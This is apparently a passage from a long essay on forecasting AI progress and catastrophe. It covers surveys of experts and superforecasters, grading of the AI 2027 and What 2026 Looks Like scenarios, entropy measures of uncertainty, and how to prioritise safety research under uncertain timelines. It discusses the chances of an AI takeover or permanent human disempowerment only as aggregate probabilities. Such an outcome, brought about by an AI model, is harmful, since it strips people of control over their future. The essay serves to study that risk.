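Their overall answer was five times the product of their probabilities for the premises. Part of this gap may come from multiplying medians, because the median person on one question may not be the median person on the next. But some individuals' answers had a gap too. In Good Judgment's table of the first-round forecasts, one person's premises multiply to 0.4%, but their overall answer was 15%. Another's multiply to less than 0.01%, but their overall answer was 5%. Either they were thinking of other routes to catastrophe or their numbers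 for the premises didn't match their beliefs.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only slightly in response. He found the written arguments unpersuasive and was unsure how much the superforecasters' record on short-term questions should count on a question about 2070.

### How much the 2026 panel expects AI to matter

Catastrophe is only one possible consequence, so some surveys ask more broadly how much AI will change the world. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 2026 panel to rate AI's effect by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8, a technology of the century, and agriculture is at level 9, a technology of the millennium. The rise of humans is at level 10.

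| Level by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (like electricity) | 35% | 34% |
| 9 (like agriculture) | 24% | 23% |
| 10 (like the rise of humans) | 11% | 8.5% |

Experts gave AI a 35% chance of mattering at least as much as agriculture by 2040. Their median answers imply a lower chance, about 20%, of AGI by 2039. This suggests that many think AI could transform society before it meets the panel's demanding definition of AGI.

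The ratings have risen since summer 2025. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average expected level went from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely result rose from 38% to 53%. Most people changed their ratings little, and 11% lowered their expected level by more than one point.

A high level can be good or bad, since a cure for ageing and human extinction could both be level 10. The panel therefore answered a separate question about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. In response, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected a positive effect, but only 42% of the public did. Among experts, 72.7% thought AI would make people better at solving problems, but 68.4% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships.

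### Surveyed chances of catastrophe

Researchers have asked about the worst outcomes for more than fifty years. Müller and Bostrom describe a 1972 poll in which the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered a question on the risk of machines taking over human affairs called it negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

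In their 2012 and 2013 survey, Müller and Bostrom asked how human-level AI would affect humanity in the long run, assuming it would exist at some point. On average, respondents gave an 18% chance of an existential catastrophe. The average was 24% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, 8% among the most-cited AI authors and 6% among members of a Greek AI association. As with their question about superintelligence, the overall figure depends heavily on who replied.

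In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Based on comparisons in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the superforecasters put the total chance of human extinction by 2100 at about 1% and the experts at about 6%. Both groups considered AI the most likely cause. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction caused by AI alone at 0.38%, according to *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk*.

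In the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, cited on the same page, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment within roughly a century, and the mean estimate was 14.4%. These figures are hard to compare with the superforecasters' 0.38%, which covers only extinction.

A more recent survey found a similar split, though it asked about extreme social changes rather than extinction. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. The experts gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, and the superforecasters gave 8%. When told to assume that AI could beat human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts gave 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%.

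The two groups disagreed widely about the consequences. The questions covered disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' answers but did not close the gap. Experts generally thought that a threefold acceleration would mean AGI had arrived. Superforecasters were divided on that, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme results. With only 18 participants, the exact medians mean little, but the pattern matches the answers to Carlsmith's premises.

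### Why argument did not close the gap

The tournament was supposed to bring forecasters' views closer together, and it largely failed. One participant, commenting on Carlsmith's report of the superforecasters' answers, said that their group had hardly argued at all. If that was typical, the tournament shows little about whether argument brings forecasters closer to agreement.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested this more directly in April and May 2023, with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the "concerned" group, made up of experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. After two months of working together, neither group had moved far towards the other. Participants could summarise the opposing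 arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

The two groups also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds, and wanted ones that events would settle by 2030. Learning the answer to one of the best would be expected to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about 1 point. The groups also had different cruxes, so evidence that would worry one might not worry the other.

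Much of the disagreement came from the groups' different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity is hard to wipe out, so they wanted strong evidence before predicting extinction within decades. The concerned group started from the harm humans have done to less intelligent species, and wanted strong evidence that AI would treat humans differently. Both starting points are reasonable, and no past cases show which is better.

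The gap narrowed when the forecasts covered a longer period and a broader range of harms. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also highlights this result. The groups therefore disagreed much more about how soon and how completely AI might harm humanity than about whether it could. Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) later published the study in *Risk Analysis*.

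### How these estimates fail

When an outcome is vaguely defined, forecasters who disagree about words or values can seem to disagree about events. In the first round of Good Judgment's project, answers to premise 6 ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Carlsmith regards that premise as largely a question of ethics, because it asks how bad it would be for humans to lose power permanently. Replacing his 95% with the superforecasters' 40% cuts his total from 5.1% to 2.2% without changing any prediction about what AI will do. One forecaster gave two sets of answers because "strategic awareness", a term defined earlier in the chain, had two plausible meanings.

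The format of a question can also suggest an answer. Müller and Bostrom asked people to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to existential catastrophe. Someone with no idea could give each outcome 20%, which is close to the average of 18% for the worst one. The large differences between groups show that not everyone did this, but a yes-or-no question might have produced lower numbers for catastrophe.

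By the time anyone learns whether premise 5 is true, it will be too late to use the answer. Forecasters can be scored on the earlier premises, but the superforecasters and Carlsmith both thought APS systems were likely, so the arrival of such systems would be little evidence of whose view of the consequences was right.

A forecast can also change the outcome it describes. Carlsmith notes that he would have expected nuclear weapons to spread much further after 1950 than they did, and warnings may have helped to limit their spread. Suppose his 5% estimate persuaded governments to act, and their action cut premise 4 from 65% to 20%, lowering the overall estimate to 1.6%. If no catastrophe followed, nobody could tell whether the original estimate had been too high or the warning had worked. Carlsmith's 65% already allows for some response to early failures, but readers can't tell how much. Forecasters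 could avoid this problem by giving two conditional estimates, one assuming that developers carry on as they are and one assuming a specified change in policy. These would also be more useful to anyone deciding whether to make the change.

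## Scoring past forecasts and comparing the two kinds

Forecasts of when AI would gain particular abilities and how it would affect the world now have a track record, but only for systems weaker than superintelligence. Nobody has scored a forecast about superintelligence itself, except by noting that deadlines such as I. J. Good's have passed.

### Dates for human-level AI

The longest record is for human-level AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of MIRI found 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a date. Armstrong and colleagues report that the dates up to 2100 had a standard deviation of 26 years and showed no sign of converging. Experts' dates were as scattered as everyone else's. More than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, and the ones that had already failed followed the same pattern. If the forecasters had been tracking real progress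 towards a fixed date, the predicted wait should have shrunk over the decades.

Expertise was a poor guide even in the best-known cases. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, were among the most qualified people alive. They proposed that ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, predicted that the field's optimism would fade, and it did. Armstrong and colleagues think a sensible reader at the time would have trusted the experts over Dreyfus. But Dreyfus was also overconfident when he suggested that digital computers might be close to their limits.

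More recent forecasts have changed quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares point out on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that forecasters on Metaculus expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 when asked in 2022 and in 2033 when asked in 2023. The expected wait fell from 28 years to 10 in two years. These revisions don't measure the forecasts' accuracy, and a median of 2049 would leave a 50% chance of earlier arrival. But a forecast that can move 12 years earlier in a single year is little help for planning a ten-year project.

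Forecasters sometimes move their dates later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), from the AI Futures Project, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A few months later the group began to reverse this change, and by November 2026 it had moved its dates much earlier.

### Forecasts with near deadlines

Short-range forecasts are easier to check. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included 172 questions, and events had settled 38 of them by the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four were about AI results that turned out better than most participants had expected:

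| Result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four, and the superforecasters were further off each time. The same advances in language models produced all four results, so the mistakes aren't independent. The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as was actually captured.

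Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate, but it still did not beat extending the trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly, which favours these simple rules.

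Forecasters were still expecting slow progress in 2026. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened that year's expert panel survey on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The institute asked what the longest would be by the end of the year, and the median answers were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts had expected about 1.2 doublings in eight months, and one doubling came in 18 days. A single measurement like this has a wide margin of error, and the question does not close until the end of December, but the experts had clearly not expected the figure to be so close to their year-end forecast by May.

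Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, a listener should have expected it in six to 18 months. He says his own forecasts from March 2025 also underestimated progress.

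Someone who always predicts rapid progress will look accurate after 18 months of rapid progress, even if their reasons are poor. Over longer periods, some forecasts of rapid progress have been wrong. In an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a few others at AI companies had expected AGI by now. He adds that far more people made the opposite mistake and dismissed AGI as science fiction.

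### One survey that covered both kinds

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of forecast comes from a survey that the website AI Digest ran around the start of 2025. 421 people predicted both benchmark scores and real-world effects for the end of that year, and Epoch AI published the results. The last column of the table below divides the actual change by the change the median forecaster expected, so 1 means the median forecast was exactly right and 2 means there was twice as much change as expected.

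| Quantity | Start | Forecast | Result | Actual ÷ expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
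| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

The forecasts were least accurate on the two questions about AI's effects. Forecasters greatly underestimated how much AI customers would buy and greatly overestimated how much the public would worry about it. The ratios for benchmarks are approximate because the starting scores include results from OpenAI's o3 model, which a third of the forecasters had not seen when they answered.

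Forecasters underestimated revenue partly because the survey gave them a starting figure that was partly out of date. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters also expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Many forecasters had not expected models to give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. The average Brier score for the three median forecasts is 0.26, almost the same as the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Nobody could score a fourth question, on persuasion, because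 OpenAI dropped that category from its framework.

Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. Effects also depend on what customers, voters and companies decide to do. But the survey covered only five benchmarks and a handful of effects, and benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, which leaves less room for error than revenue does. The survey is therefore moderate evidence that effects are harder to forecast a year ahead, and much weaker evidence about effects decades ahead.

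### Two scenarios checked against events

A scenario describes a sequence of events, so we can check its predictions about both AI's abilities and its effects. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario that runs from 2025 to superintelligence at the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario's first months with what happened. It gives each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means that progress was as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast.

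Overall, the pace was about 65%. With more data, they raised it to about 75% in July 2026. The individual measures varied a lot:

- The best score on SWE-Bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, when the scenario had 85%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- A leading company reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
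- Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

In the scenario's final year, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. Both calculations assume a constant pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved their 65% dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

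A pace below 1 is consistent with what the authors expected. They have said that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI and that their medians were later. One of them, commenting on *My AI Predictions for 2027*, put the scenario at about the 80th percentile for speed of progress, meaning he thought there was about an 80% chance that progress would be slower.

The authors judged most of their descriptive predictions for 2025 to be on pace. As predicted, companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants, few people used them, and coding agents started to work more like employees. The main error was the size of the leading developer's lead over its rivals, which the scenario put at three to nine months. The authors now put the lead among American companies at zero to two months. Some of the correct predictions deserve little credit because they were already true when the scenario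 came out, as the authors acknowledge in one case. Most of the scenario's large effects on society come later, so this grading is little test of them.

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, is a better test of forecasts about AI's effects because he wrote it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He foresaw chatbots earning enough by 2023 to cover their training costs, models that write notes to themselves before answering, and the spread of AI assistants in 2026. He told Collier that he had reasoned from what was already possible to the obvious next step, and had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

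He did worse at predicting AI's effects. He expected far more AI propaganda than has been noticeable, and an internet split into separate sets of technology for different political groups. He also expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage in 2024. He underestimated chatbot use, predicting that hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots regularly in 2026, and now puts the number in the billions. On the technical side, he expected developers to train agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they used coding, mathematics and web research.

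*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) split the scenario's account of 2022 to 2024 into 35 predictions:

| Year predicted | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The share of forecasts that were fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. The grader had the impression that specific technical claims had been more accurate than claims about society, which fits the 2025 survey.

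### How much to discount the grades

People tend to grade their own forecasts generously. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published a book of predictions, many of them for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split those into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them. The volunteers found 42% true or mostly true, which Armstrong and colleagues considered impressive because many of the statements were specific. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned gave him a score of 102 out of 108, or 94%.

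Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded their own work, but they chose an averaging method that made their forecast look worse. Averaging all 15 numerical predictions equally would have given a pace of 75%. They got the lower figure by averaging by category, which they did because seven of the 15 were about computing power. An outsider graded the 2021 scenario, but spent only about an hour on it and relied mostly on intuition. The grader also changed several scores after consulting Lifland, who was soon to publish *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo.

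How a grader handles revised estimates can matter as much as bias. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure came largely from benchmarks and data centres, while the most important measure, how much AI speeds up AI research, scored only 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that this score was low mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start of the scenario. They said the speedup had started lower but had grown about as fast as they expected. The forecast was wrong about how useful AI was in April 2025, but that error is weak evidence of how fast AI has improved since.

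Vague predictions are easy to count as hits. One of the 35 statements graded from the 2021 scenario was that "the hype is building" in 2022. Vagueness can also hide misses. Kokotajlo says his claims about chip factories were not numerical enough to judge properly. He thinks the effect of propaganda could be as large as he predicted or close to zero, since the people who run networks of fake accounts do not publish their results. Forecasts of social effects are harder to score than forecasts of ability, because a benchmark at least produces a score.

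Successful forecasts are also easier to remember than failed ones. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario that "He got it all right", then listed several exceptions. The outside grader found 19 of the 35 predictions fully right. If 200 people had written scenarios in 2021 and each had a 2% chance of doing this well by luck, about four would have done so. Nobody has counted how many comparable scenarios people wrote and forgot, so it is hard to say how much of Kokotajlo's success was luck. He ranked 41st out of 413 in the 2025 survey, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. That is some evidence of skill, because everyone answered the same questions. Lifland decided how those questions resolved, and kept his own entry anonymous for that reason.

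After these discounts, forecasts of measured abilities about a year ahead have the best record, although recent ones have often underestimated progress. Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive have a poor record, and forecasts of social effects have a short and mixed one. The successful capability forecasts were of the next year's scores rather than dates decades away, so they don't show that the date of superintelligence is easier to predict than its consequences.

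### Measuring uncertainty in bits

Another way to compare the two kinds of forecast is to ask how uncertain forecasters are about each. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that someone is certain of has an entropy of 0.

The 2026 expert panel answered questions about both when AI will arrive and what it will do. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, a forecast with an entropy of 0.72 bits. On average, experts gave a 70% chance that AI would reach at least level 8 on the Technological Richter Scale by 2040, meaning that it would matter at least as much as electricity. That forecast has an entropy of 0.88 bits, so on these two questions the experts seem more uncertain about AI's effects than about its arrival.

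The order reverses if we divide the answers more finely. The panel's dates split the future into five parts with a 20% chance each: before 2039, 2039 to 2050, 2050 to 2065, 2065 to 2100, and not before 2100. Levels 8, 9 and 10 had 35%, 24% and 11%, which leaves 30% for everything lower. If, for illustration, we split this 30% equally among three lower levels, the order reverses again.

| Division of the answers | Arrival of AGI | AI's impact by 2040 |
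|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes each | 0.72 bits | 0.88 bits |
| Five periods; levels 8, 9, 10 and "lower" | 2.32 bits | 1.90 bits |
| Five periods; levels 8, 9, 10 and three lower levels | 2.32 bits | 2.37 bits |

None of these changes reflects new information about AI. Splitting an outcome of probability p into finer outcomes increases the forecast's entropy by p times the entropy of the split. For example, if "AGI before 2100" has a probability of 0.8, dividing it into four equally likely periods adds 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 bits, which raises the total from 0.72 to 2.32 bits.

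If we split dates at a forecaster's own quartiles, each of the four periods has a 25% chance by definition, so the entropy is always 2 bits, whether the quartiles are three years apart or three hundred. To compare Kokotajlo's narrow timeline with Lifland's wide one, we would have to use the same calendar periods for both. But years and levels of impact have no such common set of bins. The most sensible approach is to divide each question where a different answer would change somebody's plans.

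Entropy also doesn't measure accuracy. The superforecasters gave a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad a 2.3% chance. That forecast has an entropy of only 0.16 bits because they were nearly certain it wouldn't happen, but they were wrong. Entropy doesn't measure the stakes either, since an even chance of human extinction has the same entropy as a coin toss.

### Timing hidden in questions about effects

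The question about level 8 has a deadline, so it is partly a question about timing. Suppose one person is certain that AI will eventually matter as much as electricity, but gives only a 70% chance that it will by 2040. Another is certain that AI will have had its full effect by 2040, but gives only a 70% chance that the effect will be that large. Both answer 70%, with an entropy of 0.88 bits, but the first is unsure only about when the effect will come and the second only about how large it will be. If the deadline were removed, only the first person's answer would change, to 100%.

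Some of the experts' uncertainty about AI's impact by 2040 must come from their uncertainty about when AI will become capable enough. The panel published only the combined answer, so we can't say how much without also asking the experts to suppose that AGI arrives in a particular year.

Outcomes can depend on the date too, since an early arrival leaves less time to make AI safe and prepare institutions. Suppose early and late arrival are equally likely, with a 30% chance of catastrophe if arrival is early and 10% if it is late. The overall chance is 20%, which amounts to 0.72 bits of uncertainty. Learning the date would leave 0.88 bits if arrival was early and 0.47 if it was late, an average of about 0.68. That would remove only about 6% of the uncertainty about the outcome, but the date could still matter a great deal for a decision because early arrival triples the risk.

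A forecast of when superintelligent AI will arrive can leave open what it will do. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings that branch from roughly the same point, one in which developers race ahead and a more hopeful one in which they slow down. Expectations about what AI will do can also affect when it arrives, because people who fear the consequences may delay it.

### What new evidence could settle

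New measurements of AI's abilities and of how much it speeds up research mainly reduce uncertainty about dates, and they help most when they concern an input that the answer depends on. Ajeya Cotra's earlier model for dating transformative AI came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power that money would buy. According to a retrospective by Scott Alexander that a commenter quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, it was wrong about how quickly algorithms would become more efficient. Cotra had assumed about 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243. Better evidence about that rate would have improved the forecast more than greater precision about everything else.

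The same measurements are less useful for settling what will happen afterwards. Second Thoughts argues that people who expect explosive change and people who expect a slower, messier process make much the same predictions until AI becomes far more capable. Lifland replied that evidence distinguishing the views would appear before then, but that it would need careful interpretation, so many people might not change their minds. Figures on revenue, use and employment could help, since they show how long new abilities take to change the economy. Epoch AI recommends collecting many more of them.

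Evidence about an AI's goals would be most directly relevant to whether superintelligence would be catastrophic, but it is the hardest to obtain. Another commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* noted that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. The commenter hoped that research into how AI models work internally would eventually produce a measure that people could score like a benchmark.

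Accuracy on short-term questions has not shown whose judgment to trust about AI's consequences. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and the probabilities they gave to various catastrophes by 2100. The next group of questions closes in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, that would be strong evidence against the superforecasters' dates for AGI, but not against their estimates of the chance of extinction.

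## Choosing safety research when the date is uncertain

Someone choosing between research projects can't wait for forecasters to agree on a date. They can still estimate each project's leverage, which is how much good a unit of effort does if AI arrives at a given time, and weight it by how likely that time is:

value = P(date 1) × leverage at date 1 + P(date 2) × leverage at date 2 + …

Suppose a researcher could spend the same effort on a quick project, such as testing the monitoring that AI companies use now, or on a five-year project, such as founding a field of research. The quick project has a leverage of 4 if superintelligent AI arrives within five years, because few other people are working on the problem. If it arrives later, the quick project has a leverage of 1, because somebody else would probably have done the work by then. The five-year project has a leverage of 0 if superintelligent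 AI arrives before the project is finished and 3 if it arrives afterwards.

| Timeline | Chance of arrival within five years | Value of quick project | Value of five-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 70% | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Broad | 20% | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Long | 5% | 1.15 | 2.85 |

The quick project is better if the chance of arrival within five years is above one in three, and the five-year project is better if it is below. This threshold depends on the leverage estimates. If the five-year project's leverage after a late arrival were 10 instead of 3, the threshold would rise to 69%. If the quick project's leverage after an early arrival were 8 instead of 4, the threshold would fall to 20%.

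### Why Ord plans for a wide range of dates

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord argues that most people should have a broad timeline rather than a short or long one. Smart, informed people from several fields disagree about the date. Anyone who settles on a narrow range must assume that those who disagree are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly. Among equally well-informed people, the others should be seeing things more clearly about half the time.

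Ord adds that many experts known for a single date consider a wide range of dates plausible. When Ord wrote, Daniel Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely single year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he gave only a 27% chance that this would happen by then, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord divided this forecast by US presidential term, which gave 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for all later ones. A plan that suited only the next term, the most likely one, would have had a 65% chance of being wrong about the term.

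Ord himself forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He uses this threshold because projects that would produce their benefits after it are likely to be badly disrupted. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

Disagreement among forecasters is a weaker reason for a broad timeline when they mean different things by "AI" or when some haven't seen the latest evidence. Months after Ord wrote, Lifland and colleagues forecast much earlier dates, partly because of METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic.

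Anyone who follows Ord's advice has to give such forecasts some weight too. Suppose they give two-thirds weight to Ord's 20% chance of arrival within five years and one-third to a forecaster who says 80%. Their own estimate is then 40%, which is past the flip point in the example above, so the quick project comes out ahead by 2.2 to 1.8. A broad timeline therefore doesn't always favour long projects.

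### Why a five-year project can survive

After publishing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, Ord thought AI was too close for him to write another. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving in that time at about one in five, so the book would keep about 80% of its expected value. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he says even a 50% loss matters little if a project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternatives.

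The 80% figure accounts only for the risk of finishing too late. Ord acknowledges that direct work on AI safety may also do more good now than later because fewer people are doing it now, and that this can matter more than the risk of being late. In the example, a 20% chance of early arrival lowers the value of the five-year project from 3 to 2.4 but raises the value of the quick one from 1 to 1.6. Ord guesses that when someone's best option would take 5 to 10 years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

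Ord's examples of successful long projects are impressive. In 2009 he and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago, Ord didn't know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to found. It now has hundreds of practitioners. But because Ord chose these examples knowing that they had succeeded, they show how much a long project can achieve, not how often such projects fail.

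Ord also warns that the world will have changed if AI arrives late. By 2035 other companies may lead the field, China may make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment may have changed what voters want from governments. People preparing for a late arrival should therefore avoid plans that depend on today's companies, politicians or techniques.

### Spreading the work across dates

Ord thinks individuals should specialise rather than prepare for every date, while the safety community as a whole covers every plausible period. In the interview he compares this to a town near a volcano that might erupt within one year or after ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, but it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava.

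In a simple model, a community divides its effort between early and late arrival, and each doubling of the effort aimed at a period adds the same amount of good, multiplied by the leverage in that period. The best share for each period is then proportional to its probability times its leverage. If early arrival has a 20% chance and three times the leverage of late arrival, the community should aim 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.8), or 43%, of its work at early arrival. At a 70% chance, the share rises to 88%, leaving 12% for late arrival. The best choice for one person therefore also depends on what others are already doing.

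Ord thinks governments and most of society do far too little to prepare for an early arrival. He suspects that people who already work on making AI go well focus too much on an early arrival and neglect projects that need five or more years. He is less sure of this, because it is hard to know what all of them are working on.

These ideas go back to Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), in which he argued that people are "nearsighted" about the future. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, so early specialised research may address the wrong problem. He thought it plausible that such research was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later. Work on recruiting people or choosing a better direction could be worth ten times as much if done early, because its benefits build up over time.

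Ord therefore recommended spending the following decade mainly on direction, skills and growth, and leaving more of the specialised research for later decades. At the time, Müller and Bostrom's survey suggested that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. Ord's median for transformative AI is now 12 years away. By his reasoning, specialised research should make up a much larger share of the work now than it did in 2014.

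### Which work gains from each date

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares leverage across three dates by which AI might have fully automated AI research, leaving aside how likely each date is.

| Full automation by the end of | Work that gains most |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques; direct work by experienced researchers and policymakers; investing in the companies that lead today |
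| 2035 | Large-scale funding of safety work; outreach to students; support for politicians who now hold or seek junior offices |
| 2045 | Building a safety research community in China; work on making the future better if humans stay in control |

Some of the work listed for 2035 would also be useful for 2045, and vice versa. The difference between funding and direct work exists because money is hard to spend well quickly. If AI research is automated by 2027, safety organisations won't have time to train many new people or start large projects. With a later date, funders could increase their spending gradually, and might also have longer to pay for research by AI systems that people can still control.

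Resources can also grow. According to Forethought, the effective altruism community, which includes many people who work on AI safety, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. Two years of such growth would multiply its resources by 1.2 to 1.6, and ten years by 2.6 to 9.3.

Taylor and MacAskill estimate the value of work to prevent an AI takeover by multiplying how much the work reduces the chance of a takeover by how good the future would be without one. Each estimated how good that future would be by multiplying the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, having enough people with good values in power, and avoiding serious mistakes in developing and combining those values.

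| Estimated value of a future without AI takeover (best possible = 1) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

MacAskill's numbers are much lower than Taylor's, mostly because he gives a 14–20% chance that people with good enough values will have power, while Taylor gives 55–65%. But only the ratios between dates matter here. On Taylor's numbers, the future is worth 1.29 times as much if AI arrives in 2035 as it is if AI arrives in 2027. On MacAskill's, it is worth 1.54 times as much. Suppose a researcher could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point if AI arrived in 2035. Preparing for 2027 has more leverage only if they could cut the risk by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points if it arrived in 2027.

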